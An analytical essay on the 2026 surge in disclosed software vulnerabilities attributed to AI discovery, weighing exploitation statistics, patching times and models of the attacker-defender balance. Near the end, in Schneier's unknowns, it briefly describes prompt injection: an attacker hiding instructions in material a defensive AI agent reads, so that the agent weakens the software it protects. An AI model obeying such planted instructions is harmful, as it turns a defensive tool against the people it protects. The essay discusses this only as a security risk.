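Forecasts of the year's CVE total were far too low. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted close to 60,000, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. In June it forecast about 66,000, and the actual count passed that in mid-September. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites a later projection of 96,000, which the count passed in November. If CVEs keep appearing at October's rate of about 557 a day, the year will end with around 125,000.

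Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", according to Cornelißen. Far fewer CVEs have a documented link to AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck knew of 1,061 by the end of June, about 3% of the half-year's total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that it had traced 442 to Anthropic by 9 November, or 0.5% of the year's CVEs. These counts are certainly too low, because CVE records have no standard field for recording that AI found a flaw.

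The case for "a majority" therefore depends mostly on timing. Other causes were already raising the number of reported vulnerabilities before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Greig reports that first-quarter submissions to the government database were a third higher than a year earlier. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions that organizations that assign CVEs were clearing old backlogs, that GitHub was publishing more advisories, and that there was more software.

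If growth had stayed at a third all year without the new models, there would have been about 56,000 CVEs by 13 November. The actual count was about 44,000 higher. That excess is three-quarters of the increase over 2025 but less than half of the year's CVEs. Some of it will come from clearing a backlog, but some of the first quarter's growth may already have been due to AI. On this rough estimate, AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

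Some of the additional flaws were serious. Google rates a flaw high-risk if attackers could exploit it reliably and without major obstacles, often on a wide scale. Disclosures of such flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, slightly faster than the total. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. According to Markovic, Google attributes this difference to research programmes pointing their AI agents at the most sensitive code, so the difference is weak evidence of what AI would find in ordinary programs.

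### How many flaws attackers used

Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6. The subheading of *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) overstates the rise as "almost 100%". The article's own rounded averages, 10.5 and 18 a month, give a rise of 71%.

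Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 130, well above the record of 100 in 2023. Annual totals had stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, which was the best numerical evidence of stability before AI, and a total of 130 would break that pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group may still revise the count, as it did for earlier years.

Google attributes the growth in exploitation mainly to N-days, and suggests that attackers may be using language models to turn published fixes into exploits. But if the 141 include all the zero-days, Google's averages imply that N-days rose from about 3 a month to between 6 and 7, which accounts for only half of the increase or slightly more. N-days did grow much faster than zero-days in proportion, more than doubling.

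A sharper pattern appears when the exploited flaws are divided by risk. Those that Google rates high-risk went from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, a fourfold rise in the monthly rate. The rest went from 99 to 66, which is 8.25 a month in both periods. All of the growth was therefore in the most useful flaws. (An attack might lead Google to raise a flaw's rating, which would exaggerate the pattern.)

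Google's count is small because it covers only attacks that its analysts know about and can confirm. Two public catalogues are longer. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, keeps one to tell federal agencies what to fix first, and VulnCheck keeps a larger one. VulnCheck says it added 884 flaws to its catalogue in 2025. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) says the company found the first evidence of exploitation for another 495 in the first half of 2026. By 13 November the number for the year was 1,363. The website Zero Day Clock merges several catalogues and dates each flaw by its first listing in any of them.

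The table compares monthly rates in 2026 with the monthly average for 2025.

| Count | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Exploited flaws, 2026 | Change in monthly rate | Change in CVEs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, January to June | 884 | 495 | +12% | +47% |
| Zero Day Clock, January to August | 852 | 674 | +19% | +80% |
| Google, January to August | 127 | 141 | +67% | +80% |
| VulnCheck, to 13 November | 884 | 1,363 | +77% | +140% |

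If attackers exploited a fixed share of disclosed vulnerabilities, the last two columns would match. If they could exploit only a fixed number, the fourth column would show no change. Every row falls between these two cases, though the Google row is fairly close to a fixed share and the first two rows are closer to a fixed number.

### The steady 1.4%

VulnCheck's figures show that the exploited share of vulnerabilities fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck describes the share as stable at about 1.4%, which is true only within 2026, where it is still 1.4% (1,363 out of 100,222).

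When the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited holds steady, the number exploited grows as fast as the number disclosed, so a steady share is less reassuring than people often suggest. VulnCheck added about 82 flaws a month to its catalogue from January to June and about 194 a month from July to mid-November, and CVEs rose in almost the same proportion. If those additions reflect what attackers were doing, exploitation kept pace with discovery in the second half of the year.

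There is some reason to doubt that they do. The merged count on Zero Day Clock, which includes VulnCheck's list, had reached only 674 by the end of August. Roughly doubling that in the next ten weeks would be very abrupt, and part of the increase may come from a change in what VulnCheck records. VulnCheck's list has grown that way before. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) quotes VulnCheck as saying that CrowdSec, a network of servers that share reports of attacks, became an important new source in 2025.

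The share is lower and falling in CISA's catalogue. The agency reportedly added 324 flaws by 27 November, up 45% from 224 in the comparable period of 2025. New CVEs rose by about 140%, so additions fell from about 0.5% of new CVEs to about 0.3%.

A recent case shows why the two catalogues differ. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free program for medical records. More than 100 CVEs for it appeared in November, many published by VulnCheck. VulnCheck then put vulnerable copies of the program online in seven countries as decoys. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours. In 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 addresses on eight OpenEMR flaws. VulnCheck added all eight to its catalogue, and CISA added none.

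CISA's list probably misses many real attacks. VulnCheck's method is quicker and catches some of them, but its catalogue is built partly on decoys, so it also grows when VulnCheck puts out more decoys. Attacks on decoys harm no one, and many of the attacks in the catalogue may have had few victims.

Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by CVEs, largely because the growing number of organizations that assign CVEs inflates the totals. The yearly counts of exploited flaws and CVEs also cover different flaws, since attackers often start using a flaw years after its disclosure. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, only 422 had CVE identifiers from that year, according to CyberScoop. The exploited share for 2025 is therefore 1.8% if the older flaws are included and 0.9% if they are not.

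In a widely reported finding, VulnCheck saw evidence of exploitation for 14 of the 1,061 CVEs it attributed to AI, or 1.3%. Poireault reports that this roughly matches the rate for all vulnerabilities, but that overall rate of 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws. The fairer comparison is with the 0.9% rate for flaws from the same year, which implies that attackers exploited a slightly larger share of AI-found flaws than of others. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, so the data fit either conclusion.

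One of Google's examples shows how a defender's discovery can help attackers. Hacktron AI's research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which gives its users extensive access. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. The intruders stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

### How fast attackers move

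Estimates of the time to exploit range from hours to most of a year. Healey's figure was three hours, down from ten months five years earlier. Poireault reports that VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, found a median of 242 days for the 1,732 flaws in CISA's catalogue. The figure in Pogorelec's (2026) title, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, is Rapid7's result for the third quarter of 2026.

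People disagree mostly because they include different flaws. The table compares Heaton's distribution with that of CrowdSec, which tracked 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026.

| Time after publication | CISA's catalogue | CrowdSec's network |
|---|---|---|
| Within a week, or before publication | 24.9% | 63% |
| 8 to 30 days | 7.5% | 22% |
| More than 30 days | 67.6% | 15% |

Heaton counts the days until CISA lists a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. CISA also lists many old flaws, and a quarter of those in its catalogue had been public for more than 1,348 days. CrowdSec sends its servers a detection rule when a new CVE needs one and watches from then on, so it mostly detects attacks on new flaws. Someone who switched from Heaton's distribution to CrowdSec's would therefore think that attackers had become far quicker, though neither distribution is wrong.

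A rise in disclosures can also shorten the average without any attacker moving faster. Suppose attackers start exploiting 0.5% of flaws within a month of publication and another 0.5% after more than a year. With 4,000 new CVEs a month, they start exploiting 20 new flaws and 20 old ones each month. If disclosures double, the new flaws rise to 40 a month, but the old ones stay at 20 because they were published in earlier years, when there were fewer disclosures. The share of attacks that begin within a month of publication then rises from half to two-thirds.

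The drop in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days is also sensitive to a small number of reports. About 200 of its 495 flaws came under attack within 31 days, and only about 50 more did by day 80. If VulnCheck had learned of 30 more attacks on old flaws, the median would have been at least two weeks longer.

Other figures in the same VulnCheck review, however, do not show a general rush to exploit new flaws in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws that attackers used within 31 days held steady at about 200, even though there were nearly 50% more CVEs than a year before. The share used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. Rapid7's 71% is for July to September, when there were many more disclosures, and a rush may have begun by then.

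How much speed matters depends on how quickly people patch. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* cites a median patching time of 43 days from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. If the unpatched share halves every 43 days, we can calculate what share of systems is still unpatched when an exploit first appears.

| Time to exploit | Systems still unpatched |
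|---|---|
| 300 days | 1% |
| 120 days | 14% |
| 80 days | 28% |
| 3 days | 95% |
| 3 hours | 99.8% |

Real patching is less regular, and some systems never get a fix. But the table shows that most of the damage comes from the time to attack falling from months to days. A further fall from three days to three hours newly exposes only the few organisations that patch within three days.

### What is known about losses

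Verizon's report is the best recent evidence on how intruders get in. According to Simulint, attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, the most common way in. That share was 55% higher than the year before, so the earlier share must have been about 20%. Because Verizon's reports normally cover the twelve months up to the previous October, nearly all of these breaches would have happened in 2024 and 2025, before Mythos Preview and most of the rise in CVEs.

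The increase in exploitation's share of breaches still matters because it shows that attackers were turning to software flaws before AI discovery took off. It does not show that there were more breaches or how much a breach cost. Exploitation's share could also have grown because phishing or stolen passwords worked less well than before.

Annual totals of reported losses for 2026, such as the American Internet-crime figures, will normally come out in 2027. Until then, the effect of the year's disclosures on the number of victims, $v$, and the loss per victim, $c$, is largely unknown. A rise in the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of either, because flaws differ widely in how many victims they affect and how much each victim loses. Cl0p's attack using a MOVEit zero-day hit more than two thousand organisations, while an attack on an obscure website plug-in may reach only a handful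 of sites with little worth stealing.

Much of the recent growth in exploited flaws has been on websites. Zero Day Clock counts 25.8 newly exploited flaws a month in web publishing tools and their plug-ins, up from 6.1 in 2021. The monthly figure for operating systems rose only from 6.9 to 7.3. Attackers can scan for vulnerable websites automatically and break into thousands of them with little effort, but most of those sites belong to small organisations. The merged catalogues may therefore have grown faster than the losses.

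The criminals who cause large losses depend less on published flaws. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 CVEs linked to ransomware were first identified through zero-day attacks, and that about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. A longer list of public CVEs therefore makes little difference to ransomware gangs. The rise in zero-days counted by Google, from 8 to 11 a month, may affect total losses more than the extra 50,000 CVEs.

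### Attackers who already have enough

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Jeremiah Grossman of the security company Root Evidence published *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn't Change a Thing* (Grossman, 2026), a strong statement of the attacker-limited account. He points out that large organisations have carried long lists of unfixed vulnerabilities for years, and that most of those flaws never caused them any loss. Attackers have exploited only 1% to 2% of all known CVEs. If attackers were short of flaws, they would have exploited more of the known ones.

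Grossman argues that criminals run a business and choose the few flaws that make them money. They could exploit many more, but their current methods already work, so in Grossman's view more unused flaws would change nothing. Grossman's company works on identifying the few flaws that matter, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

Figures on exploit code support Grossman. VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs of 2025 but found that attackers had used only 422 of that year's CVEs. Even if all 422 were among the 10,480, VulnCheck found no attacks on about 96% of the flaws with published exploits. Some of the published code was fake or did not work, which weakens the comparison. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's reviewers had examined more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, about 40% more per month than in 2025. Many of the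 files they reject contain no exploit.

If Healey's figures are right, the time to exploit a vulnerability fell by a factor of more than 2,000 in five years. Reported American losses to online crime rose only about fivefold from 2020 to 2025, and little of that increase came from software flaws. Losses did not rise as sharply partly because faster exploitation stops mattering once nearly everyone is exposed, as the patching table above shows, and partly because a break-in is only one step in a crime.

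Grossman offers two explanations for why attackers leave most flaws alone. They may prefer the tools and methods they already have, or there may be too few attackers to use every flaw. Making exploits easier to produce changes little if attackers don't want more flaws, but if they lack the time to use more, AI gives them that time.

If a shortage of attackers' hours limits attacks, as the attacker-limited account holds, AI could ease that limit. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working Windows exploits for about $2,000 each. A gang with such a model can afford to exploit flaws that were not previously worth an expert's time, and to attack victims that were previously too small to be worthwhile. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety, note growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations.

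How much this helps attackers depends on where their hours go. Take a gang with 2,000 working hours a year that needs 100 hours to build an exploit and another 100 to find victims, break in and collect the money. It can run 10 campaigns. If AI cuts the building to 5 hours, the gang can run 19, so exploits that are 20 times cheaper do not even double its output. If AI also cuts the rest of the work to 20 hours, it can run 80. (These numbers are invented.)

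### Testing the two views

Under the strict attacker-limited account, the number of exploited flaws should stay level when disclosures rise. Every count in the table of exploited flaws rose, by 12% to 77%. Better recording explains some of that, but the fourfold rise Google found in exploited high-risk flaws is hard to explain that way. Grossman speculated that with AI, 99.999% of vulnerabilities might go unexploited. At that rate, about one flaw would be exploited in 2026, but Google alone had found 141 exploited flaws by August.

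If AI had removed the labour limit entirely, attackers should have moved far down the list, to flaws that they used to ignore. Google's data show no such movement, since exploitation of flaws below high risk stayed at 8.25 a month while disclosures doubled. OpenEMR is similar on a small scale. Attackers reached the decoys within a day, which suggests that labour was not holding them back, but of more than 100 new flaws they used only six. (The other two under attack dated from earlier in the year.)

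Both sets of facts make sense if attackers want only certain flaws and those flaws are scarce. Grossman is then right that attackers will never use most CVEs, but a shortage of the flaws they do want can still limit them. AI discovery increases the supply of those flaws along with all others. On this reading, the total number of CVEs is a poor warning sign, and the number of reliable, remotely exploitable flaws is a better one. The attacker-limited account still holds for the other 97% of disclosures.

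Old flaws also remain useful to attackers. In mid-2026, 46% of the exploited flaws tracked in Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) dated from 2025 or earlier. Attackers who get in through a flaw that has been public for a year don't need an AI model to find new ones.

It is less clear whether AI has reduced the work that follows a break-in, which makes the difference between 19 campaigns and 80 in the example of the gang. Recorded Future (2026) counted 215 actively exploited flaws and found that intruders kept using established methods once inside, whether the vulnerability was new or old. This does not show that labour still limits attacks, because software could carry out the same methods with much less human work. Losses could therefore rise greatly without any new kind of attack, and defences against the existing kinds would still work.

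## Where might the balance settle in the long run?

The attacks of 2026 are a poor guide to the long run, because most forecasters expect the first years of AI-driven vulnerability discovery to be the worst. Anthropic, Schneier and Healey all predict a dangerous transition, but they disagree about what will follow and who will be safe then.

People also mean different things by a balance between attackers and defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists several, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how much each side has to spend. Defenders could do better on one of these and worse on another, for instance by spending far more to suffer slightly less damage. Lohn thinks asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the aim is to push it towards defence either way. A forecast still needs a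 specific quantity, and a useful one here is the number of flaws attackers can use against a given victim.

### Finding flaws before release

Anthropic is the most optimistic of the three. Its *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) predicted in April that defence would dominate in the long run, partly because the models would write safer code. In May Anthropic added that developers would use such models to catch bugs before deploying their software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that many partners were already doing so, and Anthropic hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

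The timing of defenders' searches matters. For example, suppose programmers release 100 new flaws a year, attackers and defenders search the released software equally well, and defenders immediately fix whatever they find. Each side finds half the flaws first, so attackers gain 50 zero-days a year and keep each one until defenders find it too.

| Situation | New zero-days per year | Average life of each | Attackers' stock |
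|---|---|---|---|
| Each side finds a given flaw in 10 years on average | 50 | 10 years | 500 |
| Both sides search ten times as fast | 50 | 1 year | 50 |
| The same, but makers find 90% of flaws before release | 5 | 1 year | 5 |

When both sides search faster, the attackers' stock shrinks but they still gain 50 new zero-days a year. A spy agency that wants years of quiet access loses a lot when a zero-day lasts one year instead of ten. A ransomware gang that needs one good weekend loses almost nothing. Searching before release helps against both, because attackers rarely see unreleased code. (Open-source projects are an exception. They publish code as they write it, so they would have to search each change before accepting it.)

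The permanent advantage in the last row of the table is hard to sustain. A maker checks a release with the models of that year, but attackers can search the same release with later models for as long as anybody runs it. Anthropic sees no reason to think that models' security skills will stop improving at Mythos Preview. Makers can therefore keep the advantage only if no flaws remain in their programs that any model could find, or if they keep searching their old releases. Even then, they would lose it if programmers started releasing flaws much faster than before.

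### Flaws in AI-written code

AI may well speed up the release of flaws because it produces so much new code. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, puts AI's share at half of all code. If programmers ship three times as much code as before with the same density of flaws, new checks must catch two-thirds of the flaws to keep the number released from rising. Checks that catch 90% would cut that number to 30% of its old level.

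Veracode, a company that sells tools for checking code, has tested more than 100 models on programming tasks. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% in 2026, up from 55% a year earlier. Nearly all the code compiled, but in about 44% of the tasks, models given no instructions about security introduced a flaw from the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the main web application risks. The average includes many models that few professionals would choose, but even the best model in summer 2026, GPT-5.5, failed nearly a third of the tests. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. By late October, Claude and GPT-6 led the ranking, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, described progress as slow.

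*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports harsher results from a study by Ilya Kabanov, who gave four recent models 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was built around. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

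In May, Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* argued that AI has become much better at writing software and will keep improving, so it will write more secure software, and defenders will have the advantage in the "endgame". Tests by Kabanov and Veracode weaken this argument. Models became far better at writing code that works in Kabanov's tests, but security hardly improved in a year in Veracode's, so general progress in programming has not yet been enough to make the code much more secure. These tests were built around particular mistakes, so they can't show how many flaws ordinary AI-written code has, or whether human programmers would have done better.

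Models that can find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD still make elementary mistakes in the code they write. These tests measure a first draft, and a model that is writing a feature isn't searching it for flaws. Schneier blames training on insecure code, and users who have AI write programs without understanding security. He adds that tools for finding flaws should make it easier to train models to write secure code. Even without better training, a second model could search the first draft and remove many of the mistakes. People who can't read the code are the least likely to ask for this check, so its benefit depends largely on whether coding tools run it automatically.

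### Software written on demand

Schneier is optimistic about the long run partly because of "instant software", programs that an AI writes on request for one person or organisation. Somebody might ask for a spreadsheet, use it for an afternoon and delete it. An attacker would usually have no copy to study, and any flaw would disappear with the program. The world's code would also vary much more, so one flaw would no longer expose millions of identical copies, which is what happened in the days of the worms.

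Schneier nevertheless expects many of these programs to stay on networks for a long time, and expects people to upload some to shared libraries, where attackers can download them. The programs may also vary less than they seem to. If millions of people ask the same model for similar programs, it may repeat a mistake in many of them, and an attacker can learn about the mistake by asking for a similar one.

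Schneier presents this as an optimistic vision and lists five unknowns on which it depends. Some evidence now exists on most of them.

| Schneier's unknown | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| How well AI finds flaws in commercial software without the source code | Mythos Preview crashed Windows using 18 of 21 flaws, though it could compare the program before and after each repair |
| How much better AI will get at writing secure code | Almost no change in a year of Veracode's tests |
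| How quickly AI can write reliable fixes and customers can install them | Large vendors release many more fixes than in 2025, but installing them still takes a lot of human work |
| How plentiful and subtle flaws are, and how well attackers coordinate | The flaws that current tools can find look scarce in curl and plentiful in the Linux kernel; little is known about coordination |
| Whether attackers can manipulate the AI that defenders use | Schneier isn't sure that anyone will ever solve prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI reads |

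The last unknown becomes more important as defenders hand more work to AI. In Schneier's best case, AI agents continuously scan all the software on a network and repair flaws as soon as they find them. An attacker who could deceive one of those agents might get it to weaken the programs it protects. Such a network would also need new software licences, because vendors currently control when customers get security fixes.

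Schneier and Raghavan, writing on Schneier on Security, expect the advantage to go to the defence "eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant attacks.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the most general argument that defenders win in the end. Their main subject in *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* is what happens to the relative value of attackers' and defenders' investments as both grow. They let $A$ and $D$ be the effort that attackers and defenders put into searching a system with $N$ flaws, and measure effort so that one unit buys one expected discovery. In these units, the earlier formula for the zero-days that attackers can expect becomes

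$$E[S]=\min(N,A)\cdot\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

They measure the balance by the least attackers can spend to reach a given level of success. The table shows this minimum for 10 flaws and a target of one expected zero-day.

| Defenders' effort | Effort attackers need | Defenders' effort per unit of attackers' effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
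| 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| More than 9 | No amount is enough | – |

When defenders raise their effort from 1 to 5, attackers can keep up by less than doubling theirs. After that, attackers need more and more effort to offset each further unit of defensive effort, until no amount of searching is enough for them to expect even one zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in a model of land invasions.

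The pattern depends on saturation, meaning that defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. Missile defence probably doesn't meet this condition. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so adding missiles on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

For software, saturation means that defenders find nearly every flaw. This is possible in the model because it assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that searching stays equally productive until none are left. (It also assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are uncorrelated, but correlation would help defenders.) Garfinkel and Dafoe recognise the first limitation, saying that the long-run picture decisively favours defence only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear. They also report that diminishing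 returns leave the basic mechanism intact. That is true in principle, since a program has finitely many flaws, but if some flaws are millions of times harder to find than others, saturation may cost more than anyone will pay.

### Security as a running cost

Drew Breunig reached a less comforting conclusion from outside tests of Mythos Preview. Conffab's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) summarises Breunig's view that defenders must spend more tokens on finding exploits than attackers do. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process and AI companies charge for. "Proof of work" is the method that protects Bitcoin, where an attacker has to outspend everyone else on computing.

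The long-tailed model of discovery gives this idea some support. Suppose that both sides search at random with the same tool, and let $A$ and $D$ now be the money each has spent on one program. If a flaw has discovery rate $r$ per dollar, the chance that defenders miss it and attackers find it is $e^{-rD}(1-e^{-rA})$. If the rates range evenly over many orders of magnitude, adding up these chances gives the expected number of flaws that only attackers have found:

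$$k\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{A}{D}\right)$$

With $k=100$, as in the earlier example, equal spending leaves attackers with 69 flaws. If defenders outspend them ten to one, attackers have about 10, and at a hundred to one they have one. Because only the ratio matters, attackers have just as many flaws if both sides double their budgets, and no level of spending lets defenders stop. The formula stops holding once searchers reach the hardest flaws to find in the program, and today's tools may be close to that point in curl.

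A better model can quickly wipe out a lead in spending. Suppose, using invented amounts, that defenders have spent $10,000 searching a program and attackers have spent $100 and found one flaw. A new model then makes every flaw 50 times easier to find. If the attackers spend $1,000 on it, they can search as much as $50,000 allowed before, and they end up with about 179 flaws that the defenders missed. If the defenders first spend another $10,000 on the new model, the attackers end up with about nine. Defenders therefore have to search again with each generation of models to keep their lead.

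Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described the same uncertainty in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the optimistic case, models are only one step beyond human ability, and there is a "huge but finite" pool of flaws to find and fix. In the pessimistic case, every new model uncovers classes of flaw that nobody had imagined. Mozilla's finding that Mythos Preview found no new classes of flaw in Firefox fits the optimistic case, but it covers only one model and one program.

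The balance also depends on who pays for the search. If 10,000 companies use the same library and each contributes $100 to searching it for vulnerabilities, an attacker needs $1 million to match them. Schneier points out that such sharing greatly reduces the cost of defence, but that attackers already spread their costs by using one discovery against many victims. The owner of a custom-built program has to pay for the whole search, though the program may be worth less to an attacker.

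Steve Blank doubts that defenders can keep up without changing how they work. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) gives Blank's estimate that the side that adopts AI faster doubles its advantage every four months. At that rate, a response that would be adequate today would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. Blank thinks slow organisational change holds defenders back more than their budgets do. But so far, attacks have grown much more slowly than eightfold a year. Google's monthly count of exploited flaws rose by 67% in 2026.

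A defender's money is also sometimes better spent on faster response to break-ins than on discovery. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which a defender first invests in finding flaws and in responding to break-ins, and an attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks cost very little in the model, the defender does best to put all the extra money into faster response. Compared with a defender who can invest only in discovery, this cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the total cost by 38%. When attacks cost twice as much, the defender gains from investing in both. The figures depend on the chosen parameters, but if a defender can't stop most break-ins, it still helps to end each one sooner.

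### Protection for some

Healey expects a period like the era of the worms before security improves, with defenders struggling to patch tens of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities. Healey quotes Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber coordinator, who compares the process to a great cleansing forest fire in old software. Software could emerge with all its vulnerabilities found and fixed, and attackers would again have to rely more on deception.

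Until then, Healey expects an "AI-cyberdefense umbrella" to protect mainly two groups: the "security one percent", who have large budgets and mature security teams, and the customers of major AI companies and platforms. Even this requires engineers, managers and security teams to test and install fixes together, and governments to cooperate, which Healey thinks they have often failed to do. The umbrella also depends on politics. The American government briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models shortly before Healey wrote. Most other countries would have to entrust their defence to American or Chinese companies, if they could afford it, although Europe might build its own umbrella.

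Many systems would remain outside this balance. Healey names industrial controls, medical devices, old hospital equipment, satellites, weapons, home routers, smart appliances and baby monitors. Schneier and Raghavan explain why good discovery tools may not help such equipment. Phones, browsers and major internet services are fairly easy to patch, but the makers of connected fridges and industrial machines rarely update them and sometimes can't, even though their flaws may be just as easy to find. Likewise, in the model by Cosandal and colleagues, the second condition fails for a device that nobody patches as soon as the number of attackers starts to grow, however good discovery becomes. Schneier and Raghavan would put such devices behind strict firewalls, which the owners can keep updating.

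Unusual software has some temporary protection. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that language models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source programs. Mythos is probably least able to find or exploit flaws in medical devices, industrial controls or a regional bank's software. But an attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the missing expertise, and Anthropic's engineers may not be able to check these systems.

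Wider access to the models would help some of these organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, to the first 50 in Project Glasswing. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

Other organisations could patch their systems but don't. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Their main example is Equifax, an American credit agency. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in software it used for websites. Its staff patched most of the affected systems within days but missed one old application. Intruders got in through it in May, went unnoticed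 for 76 days, and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems.

Murphy and Stone use such cases to criticise the whole debate about which side AI favours. Models like Garfinkel and Dafoe's describe what happens as both sides invest more, but these firms often don't invest until after a serious attack. They have escaped so far because skilled attackers were few and had better targets. AI reduces the labour in each attack and lets less skilled people attack. It may also remove the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify intruders.

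The data for 2026 do not yet show whether more of these firms are being attacked. Google saw no growth in attacks on less useful flaws, which suggests attackers have not become much less selective. But attackers could use the same few flaws against many more small firms, and a count of exploited flaws would not show that increase.

BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* forecasts a "temporary defensive advantage for well-resourced actors" but no stable return to control. Its reasoning is that securing critical infrastructure may take years, while AI improves within months. Even well-resourced actors would not be entirely safe, because attackers use poorly protected devices such as home routers to reach better targets.

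### Three paths

**A temporary surge.** In this scenario, defenders would find most of the flaws that any affordable model can detect, and discoveries would then fall to roughly the rate at which programmers add new flaws. This would last only if software makers removed flaws before release faster than AI added them, and users installed the remaining fixes quickly. Software that many people check for flaws and that updates itself, such as browsers and phone operating systems, has the best chance. Anthropic's forecast and Schneier's endgame both describe this path. Memory-safe languages make it more likely by preventing many flaws.

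**Repeated surges.** If each generation of models makes many more flaws reachable, discoveries will fall after each surge only until the next one begins. The outcome then depends on the size and frequency of the improvements. In the earlier queueing example, a single fourfold improvement created a backlog that took more than two years to clear. New models arrive every few months, so if several in a row brought improvements of that size, the surges would merge into a permanent overload. Smaller improvements, such as the modest one from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, would do less harm. A head start for defenders would also shrink each surge, but only if they searched their old code again with each new model.

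In a **lasting split**, attackers would turn from well-defended software to devices that nobody can update and organisations that don't patch. This could continue long after fewer vulnerabilities were being found in browsers and operating systems, because old equipment stays in use for years. If owners replaced a tenth of the remaining unpatchable devices each year, about a quarter of today's would still be running after 13 years. The split would last even longer if the replacements also lacked updates, or if protection remained too expensive for small organisations.

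Different kinds of software could follow different paths. This split is the safest of the three outcomes to expect over the next several years, because it needs no further progress in AI. Millions of devices already lack updates, and many organisations patch slowly. The gap would narrow if buyers insisted on devices that update themselves, or if small organisations moved their systems to platforms that do the patching for them.

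## Which measurements would tell the accounts apart?

It will take years to see which path each kind of software follows. Some measurements could separate the four accounts sooner, but the yearly total of CVEs, which people quote most, is not one of them. The total is roughly a product of three things:

$$C = g \times e \times U$$

Here $U$ is the latent stock of flaws, $e$ is the share of it that searchers find in a year, and $g$ is the number of CVEs that each discovery produces under the rules at the time. If $C$ doubles, programmers may have left twice as many flaws, someone may have paid for twice as much searching, or a company like Mozilla may have started to list its bugs individually. The accounts disagree about $U$ and $e$, whose effects cannot be separated using $C$ alone.

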